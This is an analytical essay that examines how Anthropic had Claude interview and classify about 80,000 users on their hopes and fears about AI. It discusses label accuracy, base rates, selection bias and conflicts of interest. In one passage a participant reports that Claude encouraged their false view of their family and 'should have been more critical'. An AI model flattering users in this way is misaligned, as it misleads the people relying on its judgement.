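Anthropic gave figures of this kind in the appendix to a different study, from June 2025. Human raters agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was about creating content, but 84.3% of the time on what type of emotional conversation it was. For sentiment, Anthropic used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It correctly classified 92.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, but its accuracy was 67.6% on the hardest of the three standard tests. Newer models probably do better, but people and models still tend to agree less on labels that depend more on interpretation.

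Some of Claude's labels are easy to check because they have a right answer. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of each session. More than 90% of the sessions Claude had labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on its tool for analysing chats, reports that the tool recovered the topics in an artificial set of conversations with 94% accuracy. But there is no record of what the teacher really hopes for, so a researcher can only check whether another reader would choose the same label.

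In studies outside Anthropic, human coders agreed with 72% of the readings by NORC's GPT-3 chatbot, while the study of schoolchildren's discussions that Goh cites found 96% agreement. The models and tasks were so different that neither figure is much of a guide to Anthropic's classifiers.

Even an accurate classifier can badly misjudge how common a rare concern is. Claude classified 6.7% of participants as worried about existential risk, meaning that AI might escape human control or cause extinction. As a hypothetical example, suppose that only 2% raised this concern, and that Claude missed a tenth of them and wrongly gave the label to 5% of everyone else. It would then report 6.7% (1.8% labelled correctly plus 4.9% labelled wrongly), even though it had classified about 95% of participants correctly. For comparison, chance variation in a random sample of 80,508 would move a figure like 26.7%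 by only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

Bias is harder to handle than random error because it can look like a finding. About 18% of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa expressed no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see technology as a way to get ahead, and that AI may not yet have visibly entered their work. But if Claude missed more concerns in some languages, or in shorter answers, that would produce a similar gap. Human coders could test this by checking a sample of labels from each language.

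The definition of a category can matter more than either kind of error. When Claude labelled people's concerns, it classified 26.7% of participants as worried about unreliability. Another classifier, applied to the same interviews, counted anyone who said at any point that unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions, and the figure was 37%.

Outsiders used a language model to recode the 1,250 test transcripts, and their results show how much a change of categories can affect the findings. *We ran Anthropic's interviews through structured LLM analysis*, a forum post by jp8585, contrasts Anthropic's headline of "predominantly positive sentiments" with the finding that 85.7% of people had unresolved tensions, such as efficiency against quality. Both could easily be true, since people can like a tool and still worry about it.

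### What people hoped for and feared

The most common hopes were professional excellence (18.8%), personal transformation, including emotional support and better health (13.7%), and life management (13.5%). Unreliability was the most common concern, followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Overall, 67% of participants felt positive about AI.

More people mentioned unreliability, but concern about jobs and the economy best predicted how someone felt about AI overall. Perhaps people who get wrong answers from a chatbot learn to check them, while checking doesn't help someone who expects to lose her job.

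These percentages give the share of people who brought up a view, which can be much lower than the share who would agree with it if asked. About 25% of the North American participants raised jobs or the economy. In the YouGov survey, which asked about job loss directly, Anthropic found that 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day were worried about it. The two groups differ in other ways, but the form of the question probably explains much of the gap, because people who worry about jobs may not have thought to mention them to Claude.

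The same problem affected the economists who reanalysed the interviews. In 42% of cases, Claude found no clear sign of whether AI had made people more or less productive. Among the rest, the average score was 5.1 out of 7, where 2 meant no change. In Anthropic's examples, someone who finished four hours' work in half the time got a 5, and someone who built a website in days instead of months got a 7. Those scores are Claude's judgement of short remarks, and the two people might have rated themselves differently.

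Anthropic originally wrote that 67% of "people" viewed AI positively, then changed this to "interviewees" the day after publication. One of its charts still gives the average rate of negative sentiment as 33%, which is the share of all interviewees who didn't count as positive, so it apparently treats a neutral score of 4 as negative. If so, the chart overstates how negative Anthropic's customers were about AI.

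### Hopes and fears in the same person

Hope and alarm about AI tend to occur together in one person instead of dividing people into camps. Anthropic calls this "light and shade", and it is the finding closest to a qualitative insight. For example, an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Anthropic chose five pairs of benefits and harms, and Claude recorded who had discussed each side in any depth.

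| Benefit and matching harm | Mentioned the benefit | Mentioned the harm | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning; losing the ability to think for oneself | 33% | 17% | 3.0 |
| Better decisions; unreliability | 22% | 37% | 2.7 |
| Emotional support; emotional dependence | 16% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Saving time; getting no real time back | 50% | 18% | 2.0 |
| Economic empowerment; economic displacement | 28% | 18% | 3.6 |

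The ratio compares how many people mentioned both sides with how many would have done so if the two were unrelated. In the case of emotional support, 16% of participants valued it, 12% worried about dependence, and 22% mentioned at least one of the two, so about 6% must have mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have, which gives a ratio of roughly 3. About 38% of the people who valued emotional support also worried about dependence, compared with about 7% of everyone else. That is a strong connection, though most people who valued the support didn't mention the danger.

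The interview may have created part of this connection. Claude first asked about people's hopes, then asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to those hopes or to their values. Someone who has just wished for a patient listener will look for a way that wish could go wrong, and dependence is an obvious one. Participants could also anticipate the later question, because Claude told them in its opening message that it would ask about concerns. One participant published that message in *what the ai*.

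Anthropic replies that an effect of the interview's structure should be about the same for every pair, whereas the ratios ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. But the question could easily have affected some pairs more than others, because some hopes bring a matching fear to mind more readily. The ratios also have different maximums. Half of all participants mentioned saving time, so that pair's ratio could not exceed 2, even if everyone who felt they got no real time back was among them. These maximums don't explain all the variation, though. The economic pair had the weakest correlation, 0.16 compared with an average of 0.25, despite having the second-highest maximum.

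A better argument for Anthropic comes from its appendix, as reported in *What do you want from AI?*, another Substack essay. The average correlation between benefit and harm was 0.20 when people described their own experience but only 0.07 when they speculated. Claude asked how AI *could* develop, so if the question had produced the connection, it should have been strongest when people speculated.

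The essay concludes that people discover the downsides of AI by using it. That may be right, but talkative people could produce the same pattern, because someone who tells one story from experience is likely to tell another. Anthropic could test this by checking whether unrelated benefits and downsides also go together. If people who valued emotional support were also unusually likely to describe losing work to AI, talkativeness would explain some of the correlation.

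A correlation between mentions of support and dependence cannot show how the two are connected in a person's life. The South Korean participant who confided in Claude and lost a friend thought that the comfort had caused the loss. Someone else might enjoy Claude's company and worry only that lonely teenagers will come to depend on it. Both would be counted as mentioning support and dependence. Anthropic comes closer to capturing this difference when it observes that people who hoped for emotional support were more afraid of what would happen if they got it than of being denied it.

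### Who was missing, and who was asking

Everyone in the public study had volunteered and already used Claude. Even the 18.9% whom AI had not helped towards their hopes still had accounts. Someone who gave up on chatbots in October because they invented facts would not have been interviewed in December, so the study probably understates how badly AI has let people down. It also provides little evidence about people who refuse to use AI or have never tried it.

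Before the analysis, Anthropic filtered out responses that were "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", according to *Compacting*. Removing spam makes sense, but removing minimal responses could also exclude people who sincerely told Claude that they don't want much from AI.

A large sample doesn't correct for any of this, and some of the groups within it are small. Anthropic rounds the number of participants in Central Asia to zero thousand, presumably meaning fewer than 500, yet it compares their hopes and concerns with those of 23,000 participants in North America. Comparisons among users are still useful. For example, 16% of students had noticed signs that they or others were losing the ability to think for themselves, compared with 4% of tradespeople, who were nearly as enthusiastic as students about learning with AI. That difference is a good reason to study why AI might affect learning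 differently in and out of school, even if neither figure holds for people who don't use Claude.

Anthropic also had an interest in the answers. It uses the findings to improve Claude and shares them with policymakers, so the study is both market research and possible evidence in debates about AI policy, where Anthropic has a great deal at stake. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects strongly to Anthropic having Claude score what Claude's users said. Having another company's model label a sample of the transcripts would be a simple way to check whether using Claude affected the results.

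Anthropic seems unlikely to have flattered itself deliberately, because it published some embarrassing quotations. One American said Claude had encouraged a false view of their family and "should have been more critical of me". A graduate student compared confiding in Claude to an emotional affair. But Anthropic removed the names of other companies' AI products from the answers while leaving Claude's in, so readers can tell which product someone credits with a diagnosis only when it is Claude.

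The company's interest could also have affected the study unintentionally. Anthropic began by asking people what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand. A trade union studying the same people might have begun by asking what they had lost because of AI, and might have heard about hopes less often.

### What people say and what they do

Honest participants can still be wrong about their own behaviour, which is one possible reason why the professionals in the first test described their use of AI as more collaborative than it appeared in the chat logs (65% augmentation, compared with 47% in the logs). Anthropic calls this difference a "gap between perception and practice" in its section on limitations, and so assumes that the more innocent explanations it gave earlier are wrong.

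The two figures could differ even if they came from the same people and everyone described their work accurately. An editor might spend an afternoon reworking a report with Claude, then ask for six quick translations. She could truthfully say that she mostly uses AI as a collaborator, but a count of her tasks would show one augmented and six automated.

Emotional support presents a similar puzzle. *What do you want from AI?* points out that emotional conversations made up only 2.9% of Claude's traffic in an earlier Anthropic analysis, while 16% of the participants mentioned emotional support as a benefit. Someone who asks Claude for code every day but has talked to it about her divorce only twice will probably remember the conversations about her divorce when an interviewer asks what AI has done for her. In this case, interviews are a better source than traffic data for learning what matters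 to people.

In one case, the interviews and the usage data roughly agree. The economists compared the share of people in each occupation who felt that AI threatened their job with the share of that occupation's tasks that people do with Claude. When the share of tasks was 10 percentage points higher, the share of people who felt threatened was 1.3 points higher. The task figures didn't come from the interviews, so this comparison is a partly independent check on the labels.

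A stronger check would test whether the answers predict what people do later. Geiecke and Jaravel describe a study by Chopra and Haaland, who used an AI interviewer to find out why many people don't invest in shares. People's interview answers predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. Anthropic could similarly ask the people who wished for more time with their families whether they later got it and how they used it.

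### Survey, inquiry or material for others

Anthropic's published results from the 80,508 interviews are mostly the share of people in each category, which a large open-ended survey also produces. The follow-up questions gave Claude more to classify, but the personal stories don't prove that an interview was necessary. A reader who commented on *What do you want from AI?* had run large studies inside other products without conversational AI, and reported that simple open questions also brought in intensely personal answers.

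In places, Anthropic's researchers did interpret what people meant. An unusually high share of participants in East Asia, 15%, hoped for financial independence. When the researchers read quotations from these people, they noticed that many connected money with duty to their families. A Korean participant, for example, wanted to pay for their parents' retirement. An entrepreneur in Honduras, in the same category, imagined relaxing while AI built up the wealth. The two hopes have the same label, and people had to read the answers to see the difference. Cotter, De and Kumar would probably recognise this as a step towards qualitative inquiry.

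The World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" suggests that size doesn't rule out such reading. According to *Compacting*, almost 400 people worked on the project in 23 countries. The researchers stayed in poor communities, often wrote up their notes until dawn, and produced close to 10,000 pages. One team leader described a note-taker who cried silently during a discussion. Most of the people who interpreted the answers had heard them in person, and some wrote that the work had changed how they saw their own country.

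A team of 400 people could also have read all of Anthropic's transcripts. Each person would have had about 200 to read, which would take roughly a week at ten minutes each. Close reading would take longer, and the team would have needed to cover 70 languages. No one would have known the whole collection, but the readers could have compared notes, as the World Bank's teams did. Anthropic chose a faster and far cheaper method, which is better suited to counting people's hopes than to interpreting them.

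Other researchers could still interpret the same interviews. A few hundred complete transcripts, chosen at random within each region and carefully de-identified, would be enough for a serious attempt. For now, outsiders have the few interviews that participants have put online themselves, but mainly they have the quotations that Claude selected, usually without the questions that prompted them.
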